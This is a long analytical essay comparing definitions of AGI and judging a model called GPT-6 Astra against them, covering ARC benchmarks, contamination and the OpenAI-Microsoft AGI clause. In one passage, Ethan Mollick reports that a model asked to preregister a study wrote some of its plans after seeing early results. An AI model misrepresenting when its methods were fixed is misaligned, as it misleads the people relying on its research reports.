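The small systems look fairly intelligent by Chollet's measure within their narrow range, because they start with little knowledge and learn from little data. But they seem to need more examples of each rule than people do. When Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC on three examples of each of their new puzzles, without test-time training, it solved 17.6% of the test grids. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 7.4%. With 24 examples per puzzle, VARC solved 77.4%, more than any language model in the study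 solved with three examples.

### Practice and Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. ARC scores became a target for AI companies in 2025, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI published them in their descriptions of new models.

Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that keeping the test puzzles hidden was no longer enough protection, because reasoning models could benefit from practice on similar ones. As evidence, they described how Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. These are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

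Beger and colleagues in Mitchell's group tested for this kind of overfitting by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles themselves unchanged. GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. Part of the score therefore depended on a familiar format. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and suspect that the model had trained on ARC puzzles. Another possible explanation is that tables of digits are much more common than tables of punctuation marks in training text of all kinds.

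The ARC Prize Foundation responded by changing the format in ARC-AGI-3 and making the hidden games differ more from the public ones. Exposure to the public games in training could still inflate scores on them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on these games but warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did and may have been trained on them. Leaving out the benchmark's name doesn't remove this risk, since a model could recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

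A developer can also invent thousands of games and train a model on all of them. If the games are similar to the benchmark's hidden games, the score mostly reflects practice. If they are varied enough, the model may learn how to learn games in general, which is close to what the benchmark was supposed to test. There is no obvious line between the two cases, and outsiders rarely know what a company used for training.

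### Whether the goalposts moved

Each time models solved one version of ARC, the foundation released a harder one. Critics see this as moving the goalposts. The foundation replies that the series measures the residual gap, meaning what people can still learn easily and machines cannot. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", so a fixed benchmark would eventually stop measuring it.

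The charge seems unfair, because ARC Prize appears to have been fairly consistent in not treating a high score as proof of AGI. ARC Prize says it stated at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra reached 99.9%. Case and Danger describe the original ARC as a test for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence and say it is a popular misconception that it was supposed to detect AGI. On this view, passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, just as passing an eye test is necessary but not sufficient for becoming a pilot.

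The drawback of this defence is that the benchmark could then be used only to reject claims that a machine has general intelligence, never to confirm them. In December 2024, Chollet proposed a condition that would confirm AGI, writing that it will have arrived when inventing tasks "that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible".

This gives the series a stopping point, but it would be hard to tell when anyone had reached it, because designers who fail to find a task that is easy for people and hard for machines may not have looked hard enough. Finding one shows that a gap exists, but not how large or important it is. One could also look for tasks that are easy for machines and hard for ordinary people, such as solving ARC puzzles from lists of digits, but nobody would conclude from those that people lack general intelligence.

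Aguilera Briones adds that it matters who sets a threshold and who may revise it. The ARC Prize Foundation designs the tests, certifies the scores and decides when a new version is necessary. Its work loses some of its purpose if the gap closes, while the companies whose models it tests benefit from announcing that the gap has closed. Both interests are reasons to want independent tests, though neither makes anyone's claims false.

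ARC Prize deserves some credit for reporting that one of its predictions failed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games the machines completed. It now says this is still true of brute-force methods, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

### Chollet on language models from 2024 to 2026

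Chollet's assessment of language models has changed along with their scores. In their report on the 2024 contest, he and his colleagues blamed the models' poor results on fixed weights and a reliance on familiar situations. In December 2024, after the o3 preview, he described "a qualitative shift in AI capabilities" compared with the earlier limitations of language models. The same announcement includes his remark about tasks that are easy for people.

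By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues accepted that reasoning models had "non-zero fluid intelligence", but thought the models were now limited by their knowledge. They argued that the models could reliably do tasks if the training data covered the subject and the answers could be checked, while human reasoning didn't depend on knowledge in this way. They still thought that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce groundbreaking innovations were science fiction.

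The September 2026 report on Astra gives the views of the ARC Prize foundation, although Chollet reviewed it before publication. The foundation calls the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalization.

Chollet's criterion for AGI has changed little over this period, but his account of what language models lack has narrowed. The explanation from January is harder to maintain after Astra, which usually played more efficiently than the median person in games designed to make prior knowledge useless. One could still argue that Astra's training covered enough similar games, but "knowledge" would then have to include general methods for exploring an unfamiliar system, which is much closer to the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

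### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize has named some themes for its next benchmarks but has said little about what the tests would look like. It acknowledges that the games of ARC-AGI-3 are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the methods that produce its own abilities. Case and Danger also associate ARC-AGI-4 with open-ended innovation and note that no official material about it had appeared when they wrote.

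These themes may not fit the gap argument, which relies on tests that ordinary people find easy. Almost anyone can understand a grid puzzle or a small game, but most people have never invented anything important, and none can redesign their own brain. If the new tests are easy for ordinary people, they will have to use a very modest form of innovation. Otherwise, a machine that fails them may be no worse than the average person.

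Scoring will also be harder. A program can check whether a grid is correct or a level is complete, but judging whether an invention is new and useful usually takes an expert.

### What would count against the gap argument

Defenders of the argument can maintain it after any high score if they are free to look for another task. Candidates already include the easy picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that leading models still sometimes get wrong, although most of those errors come from perception. The argument is testable only if its defenders say in advance which result would refute it.

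The clearest test would use a task format made public only after the model's training had ended. The designers would choose tasks by trying them on people, without checking which ones machines fail, and would give people and machines the same information in a form that suits each. If the model matched ordinary people on the first attempt, neither practice on similar tasks nor a biased choice of tasks could explain the result. If it did so in several unrelated formats, the gap argument would be very hard to defend.

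ARC's launches come fairly close to this test, and each time language models scored close to zero at first. These results support the argument for the models of the time, although the ARC-AGI-3 harness gave models less memory than people had. But the time from launch to near-saturation has fallen from about five years to about six months, so any claim about what machines cannot do should state the date it applies to.

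A second test, based on the studies of rules, would measure reliability. Researchers could give people and current models the five uses of each rule, ten test grids per puzzle and versions with unfamiliar symbols or colours. If the gap argument is right, people who solve a puzzle will keep applying its rule when the format changes, while models will often fail to. If models applied the rule as reliably as people do, there would be much less reason to suspect that they rely on shortcuts.

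## One system judged by each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because prominent people have called it AGI and because both OpenAI and outside testers have published results for it. It clearly meets only the lowest of the standards in the sections above. For most of the others, nobody has yet given Astra the test that would show whether it meets them.

### The AGI Society's comparison

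A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the coffee test. The society, which organizes the AGI conferences, says no generally accepted empirical test exists. The benchmark scores it lists match those published by OpenAI and ARC Prize, but some entries need qualifying.

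It mentions that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels but does not name the harness. ARC Prize got that figure with the Provider Adapter, so it does not apply to the runs that scored 62.7%.

For the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the society's table cites "prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports one such result from March 2025, when judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Astra could probably do the same, though a developer can make a later model better at work tasks but worse at imitating people.

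The table also cites earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain from its design. This test is strange for a neural network because nobody can trace in detail how a large model arrived at a particular sentence, so even a dull sentence might pass.

The society is more careful about mathematics. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and verify it. The society points out that a single system does not necessarily have all the abilities spread across several. The same caution applies to its own use of earlier GPT models.

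The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed in December 2024 that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work.

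### Verdicts on Astra

In this table, "not met" means that the available results count against Astra, and "not tested" means that the decisive results don't exist.

| Definition | Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Not met | one system beating practitioners in blind comparisons across most paid work |
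| Levels of AGI, Emerging | at least equal to an unskilled person at a wide range of cognitive tasks | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 | Met | nothing likely |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | at least equal to the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | strong results in several fields, but no percentiles | Not tested | scores from skilled adults on the same wide set of tasks |
| Ability profile | full marks on all ten abilities | no published profile | Not tested, probably not met | a complete profile, including memory over days |
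| ARC Prize | learns any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Not tested beyond small games | similar results on many unrelated kinds of task |
| Marcus–Brundage list | eight of ten tasks, according to a panel | partial evidence on a few tasks | Not tested | a ruling by the judges |

The verdict on the charter depends mainly on AutomationBench, where Astra failed to complete almost 59% of the office workflows. These take place entirely on a computer, so they should suit Astra better than most paid work does. The benchmark has no human score for comparison, and a reader who considers it useless without one would instead reach the verdict "not tested".

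Other evidence doesn't suggest that employers would now prefer Astra to a person for most jobs either. Live Science reports that Astra ranked considerably lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis, the firm that ran the test, also found that Astra was worse than Sol at customer support, and estimated that it cost about 75% more per task on general evaluations.

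It is harder to say whether Astra is Competent in the sense of Levels of AGI. Astra probably does better than the median skilled adult at mathematics and programming, and its results on computer use suggest that it has narrowed one of the gaps Todd listed in early 2026, simple web navigation. His other examples included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, piloting a drone, and knowing how confident to be in a statement. A benchmark average can't show how many such tasks remain, or whether they make up more than half of skilled adults' mental work.

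*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research firm Forrester, uses "competent" for a much easier standard. Forrester defined AGI in 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Its "competent" stage requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

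Forrester's best evidence is that Astra wrote its own software libraries to solve ARC-AGI-3 games. According to ARC Prize, Astra did this in separate runs with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. In the maze game tu93, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This toolmaking is impressive, but the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

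The ability-profile definition requires a full score, and Astra would probably lose marks on at least two abilities. Forrester says that what Astra learns "dies with the run", so it would lose marks for long-term memory storage unless a grader accepts saved notes. Astra also still hallucinates, at a rate of 4.2% according to OpenAI and 51% according to Artificial Analysis. The two tests must be measuring different things, but neither result suggests full marks for accurate recall. Hendrycks and colleagues would still have to grade Astra to produce a total, which could be well above GPT-5's 57%.

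The definition in ARC Prize's report on Astra, unlike the foundation's shorter one, includes breadth as well as efficiency. Astra's result with the Provider Adapter meets the efficiency requirement in one kind of environment if efficiency means the number of actions, but not if it includes energy. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, while Astra's best run cost hundreds of dollars per game. The comparison is rough because the price of a commercial model covers much more than electricity.

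ARC Prize also says that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't meet that requirement. A newer model could most easily change part of a verdict here. GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November, and if it can do so with the Standard harness, it meets the requirement. The definition would still require evidence about skills unrelated to games.

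### The ten tasks

According to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's launch that no AI he knew of had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. There is some indirect evidence on how close Astra comes to succeeding.

| Task, in brief | Closest evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives | no direct test known |
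| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at reasoning across long documents |
| Write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | hallucination rates of 4.2% or 51%, depending on the test |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | up to 99.9% on the small, turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3 |
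| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | praise from Harvey, a legal AI company, in OpenAI's announcement |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software engineering and system administration |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | no direct test known |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | no direct test known |
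| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | helped formalize the proposed Navier–Stokes proof |

Astra probably comes closest on games and proofs. A commercial video game may require quick reactions, a sense of three-dimensional space and an understanding of its story, none of which ARC-AGI-3 tests. For proofs, Marcus and Brundage suggested that a system should have to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right, so one proof, however difficult, is little evidence that a system could do this.

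Even ordinary-looking tasks are hard when they require perfect reliability. If a model invented 1% of its citations, about one in four legal briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one invented case.

Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. The bet requires eight tasks, so a system must do at least one of these three. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI, which seems right if the baseline is a typical adult. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans. Success at eight would be very good evidence of AGI, but failure would be weak evidence against it, because almost every person would fail too.

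### Claims about earlier models

The claim that AGI has arrived is older than Astra. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that people would later recognise them as its first true examples. They admitted that these models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but thought that removing every flaw, including those that humans share, would mean building a superintelligence. Their definition is about breadth and requires little skill.

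Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived in a long line of overconfident predictions, going back to Marvin Minsky, who apparently believed in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a single summer. Past overconfidence is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what a new system can do. A stronger objection is that the models of 2023 were broad but, on most tasks, no better than an unskilled person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept this and still call the models AGI, as *Levels of AGI* does with systems in its lowest grade.

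The economist Tyler Cowen declared in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI, judging mainly by the quality of its answers to questions. He said a day later that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it that. The strongest objection is that o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that the average member of the public solved more than half the time. This doesn't refute a definition based on good answers, but it shows that a model can impress an expert in conversation and still fail at something many people find easy. Conversation is therefore a poor way to look for gaps in a model's abilities.

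Mark Gubrud, who introduced the phrase in 1997, also said in 2026 that AGI had arrived, but inventing the term doesn't give him special knowledge of which machines it describes. The speed and general knowledge of current models count in their favour under his original definition, but it also requires that a system can replace a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. Astra's results on office work make it doubtful that even a later, better model can do that.

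### The comment in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, published the most detailed argument in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and which problems they solve, without ever looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way.

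They describe three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that current language models have reached the expert tier and that it would be unfair to demand the superhuman tier, since hardly any humans reach it. If they are right about the models of early 2026, Astra qualifies easily.

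Much of the comment answers objections by pointing to a person or imaginary being with the same limitation. Language models have no body, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They rarely act unless asked, but an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent. They need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year.

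The last answer works only for definitions based on performance. The two masters play equally well today, but if the rules changed, the one who learned in a year would probably adapt much sooner. Chollet's definition measures this difference. Elisa Freschi, a commenter on Daily Nous, adds that a child and a model need such different amounts of data that they are probably doing different things.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition seems to change during the argument. It begins with tasks that humans can do, but in the reply about bodies, including tasks that involve controlling one's movements counts as an anthropocentric bias. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the comment slips from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI. A machine might be generally intelligent in a sense that would also fit an imaginary alien, yet be unable to do most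 of what people do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the comparison with other people. He argues that knowing how an answer was produced is legitimate evidence, because an imaginary look-up table could pass every test without being intelligent. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*. He says that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next token, is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

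Vannacci's condition seems too strong. Every output of a program comes from its mechanism, so no program could meet the condition, however capable. Knowing that a model learned to predict text also does not explain how it solves a particular problem, just as knowing that evolution favours survival does not explain how people do algebra. Maudlin's point is more modest and more convincing, since ARC's designers also care how a system acquired its skill.

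The comment's most serious problem is that its evidence doesn't match its definition. Winning Olympiad medals and solving PhD-level problems shows great skill at tasks with clear questions and answers, but it can't show that a system can do *almost all* cognitive tasks, many of which are longer, vaguer and involve other people. This objection doesn't require a theory of what understanding is, and better tests could resolve it.

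### Brockman and Huang on Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

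Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that the beginning of an era is a historical claim, which is hard to refute and which people can judge only in retrospect. His own verdict is "proto-AGI". Brockman had given a more testable definition earlier in the year. According to StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a summary of a podcast interview, he expected AGI to be jagged but with a floor that would let it do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer.

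By that definition, Astra's best results hardly matter, because a floor depends on the weakest ones. A system that fails more than half of a set of office workflows doesn't yet have the floor Brockman described, unless most people would fail them too.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September without defining the term. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and, according to Fortune (2026), also asked whether he had a financial incentive. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

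Intelligibberish's *Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has Arrived, ARM Ships First Data Center Chip* (2026) reports that Huang's earlier claim used a definition proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman, under which AGI is an AI that could build and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang accepted this but said that the company would not have to last, so an AI could qualify by making a popular app that earned a billion dollars, even if the company then shut down. This test is weak because it requires only one success. If a million AI agents each launched an app and one earned a billion dollars, the system would pass despite failing 999,999 times.

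ARC Prize gave the most authoritative reply to claims based on Astra's game scores, praising the result but writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because the G stands for "general".

Mike Knoop of ARC Prize sees invention as the main remaining gap, according to Bauschard. Demis Hassabis has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. A system could fail this test and still meet the usual definitions of general intelligence, since most people who meet them would fail it too.

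### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick replied to such claims in November 2026 that the newest models are *almost* AGI. In One Useful Thing, he tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than Astra, against his own fairly generous definition, which covers only work at a computer. He calls the result "Jagged AGI". The jaggedness is harder to describe now that it no longer consists of simple errors.

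Mollick asked the model to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick evaluates business plans for a living and would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this one. He stopped before launching the newsletter, partly because he worried that it would not give customers enough for their money.

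In another test, the model wrote an economics paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It found the question, the data and a clever research design, and Mollick's first impression was that the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked the model to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. The model kept its plans within the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

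A third project recreated a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors when he checked it, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. He isn't sure whether this is a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted.

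These are one person's experiments, and no human expert attempted the same assignments. They suggest that a newer model would more plausibly meet Mollick's definition, and perhaps the Competent level. They don't change the verdict on OpenAI's charter, because Mollick's definition leaves out most actual jobs.

### Disagreements that remain after fixing a definition

Some of these disputes disappear once both sides use the same definition. An AI needs a body only if the tasks include physical ones, and it must make great discoveries only if the human baseline is Einstein rather than a typical adult. Marcus could agree with Chen and his co-authors about every answer a model has given and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Further experiments would not settle that disagreement, because it comes from Marcus's stricter list of requirements.

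Other disagreements are about facts. Even if everyone accepted Brockman's definition of AGI as a system that can do almost any intellectual task at a computer, they would still need to know how reliably Astra does ordinary work. A fair test would give Astra and experienced workers the same assignments many times and count how often each got everything right. The existing scores can't settle this because they lack a human comparison, and two testers' figures for Astra's hallucinations differ by a factor of twelve.

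They would also disagree about transfer, or how well skill in one setting carries over to another. Brockman told Stratechery that many of the instructions OpenAI wrote to show earlier models how to do things at the company now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better ways on its own. This is some evidence of transfer, though it comes from the developer. Astra's success at hidden games is better evidence, but its weaker results on workplace tasks suggest that this success doesn't automatically carry over to office work.

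Mollick asked the newer model to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model worked out how to control the keyboard by reading the code of two related apps, and wrote six games at the first attempt. But this was programming, which developers have trained models to do more than almost anything else. A better test of transfer would use a kind of work that nobody had prepared the model for.

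The least settled factual question is whether Astra can learn over months. Stratechery's interviewer suggested AGI might require a model that keeps learning, but Brockman considers it a detail whether memories are stored in the model's weights or in notes. He says writing things down has worked far better than almost anyone expected. Forrester, however, says today's systems don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague has.

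To find out, researchers could give the same job to an AI and to several new employees for six months, then compare their mistakes in the last month with those in the first. The AI could use the notes that Brockman describes if it wrote them itself. A much shorter test wouldn't measure what this one is supposed to, and developers now release new models faster than anyone could complete it. Astra appeared in early September, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the middle of November.

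## What depends on the definition

From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI existed, so the definition of AGI had legal consequences. The definition also affects forecasts, because people who expect the same progress can give very different dates for AGI if they define it differently.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the wording from that announcement to the end of the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the early version of the clause, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI once OpenAI had built it.

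OpenAI's own board was to decide when it had attained AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes the company's definition, which matches the charter's except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" rather than "systems". This change would rule out a collection of specialised programs. Neither version specifies a test or the meaning of "most", so the board of one party to the contract would have decided both.

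A 2023 agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. Willison quotes a report by the news site The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The companies did not disclose the agreement, so the figure depends on The Information's reporting.

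The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's finances. At the time, OpenAI limited its investors' profits, and anything above the limit was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Under the reported definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn investors everything they were owed. That amount makes sense as the price of buying out the investors, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow program that predicted share prices well enough could earn $100 billion, while a generally intelligent machine with many equally good competitors might earn very little.

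When OpenAI could declare AGI also depended on whether its systems had to earn $100 billion in profits or only be able to. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so earning that much would have taken many years. If the ability was enough, OpenAI could have declared AGI much earlier based on a sales forecast, and Microsoft could have disputed the forecast.

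In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not say who would be on the panel, which criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The agreement also made a declaration matter less, because Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they were AGI.

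| Subject | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models developed after AGI | through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned in the announcement |
| Other companies' clouds | could not offer OpenAI's models to developers before AGI, with some exceptions | may offer all OpenAI products |
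| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a total limit |

In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed, but it did not give the definition. It is unclear whether the definition still included the $100 billion threshold, since the October 2025 restructuring had abolished the profit limit that the figure came from.

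Two months later, the companies amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft published the same wording. OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. In *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, the journalist Hayden Field (2026) concluded that both the clause and the panel were gone. Willison also thought the clause had ended.

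They inferred this reading from a phrase about payments, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later supported it. When he welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" in September, someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had any effect in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in M.G. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

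### Who gains from a loose or a strict definition

The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined, because a looser definition would have let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights sooner. These interests follow from the published terms, but it would be speculation to say that either company argued for a particular definition because of them.

The amounts at stake are only partly public. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September 2026. That total includes payments for cloud computing, which OpenAI would have owed anyway, and the share of revenue that would have ended with AGI under the 2025 agreement. Nobody outside the companies knows the split. Leaked documents put the revenue share at a net $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025.

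Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, so its stake would have offset part of any lost payments. If a verdict of AGI had saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost that income but gained about $270 million in the value of its stake. Ignoring tax, it would have been about $730 million worse off. It might have gained overall if the verdict had raised OpenAI's market value enough.

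OpenAI never declared AGI while doing so could have ended its payments. Brockman made his remark about four months after the amendment, when declaring AGI no longer affected the payments. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use without drawbacks. The timing fits his view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Astra was much more capable than the models OpenAI had when the clause was in force.

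The leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft were dismissive of the term AGI while their contract still relied on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the agreement that created the panel. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had been sceptical earlier that year about companies claiming for themselves that they had reached an AGI milestone.

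A laboratory that needs investors may benefit most from a definition of AGI that its systems have almost met. If AGI is far away, the spending is hard to justify, and if it has already arrived without transforming the economy, investors may wonder what they are paying for. This is an inference about incentives, though Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI continues to raise money on the promise of AGI while its chief executive questions the term.

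Nvidia's interest in how AGI is defined is less obvious than critics of Jensen Huang's announcement suggest. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it gains if customers believe AI is already good enough to replace expensive labour. But it may gain just as much if they believe AGI is still a few years away and will take many more chips to reach. Huang's financial interest in AI is well documented, but we can't infer from it which definition would benefit him more.

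Shane Legg of Google DeepMind called OpenAI's claim premature in September 2026. A rival laboratory has a competitive reason to say this, but there is good evidence that it was not his only motive. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still comfortable with his existing forecast, so he did not invent a stricter standard in response to Astra.

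Benchmark authors benefit when a definition makes their test relevant, and the ARC Prize Foundation also needs a gap left to measure. Critics who have long said AGI is distant may look better under a strict definition. Gary Marcus has a documented stake in his bet with Miles Brundage, but it is small and the money goes to charity. Reputation probably matters more to both men, though that is harder to document.

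### How wording moves forecasts

Aguilera Briones cites expert forecasts that differ by almost 70 years depending on the wording of the question. Experts gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116.

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job, so the date for jobs shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Respondents may have pictured a set of tests when asked about tasks and the disappearance of nurses and judges when asked about jobs. If so, the gap comes more from what the wording brought to mind than from what it required, and a more exact definition might not have removed it.

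Other forecasts use other standards:

| What has to exist | Date | Whose forecast or plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" | possibly as early as 2026 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic |
| Minimal AGI, which matches what people can typically do | 50% chance by 2028 | Shane Legg |
| A fully autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 | Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 | experts cited by Aguilera Briones |
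| Full automation of labour | 50% chance by 2116 | experts cited by Aguilera Briones |

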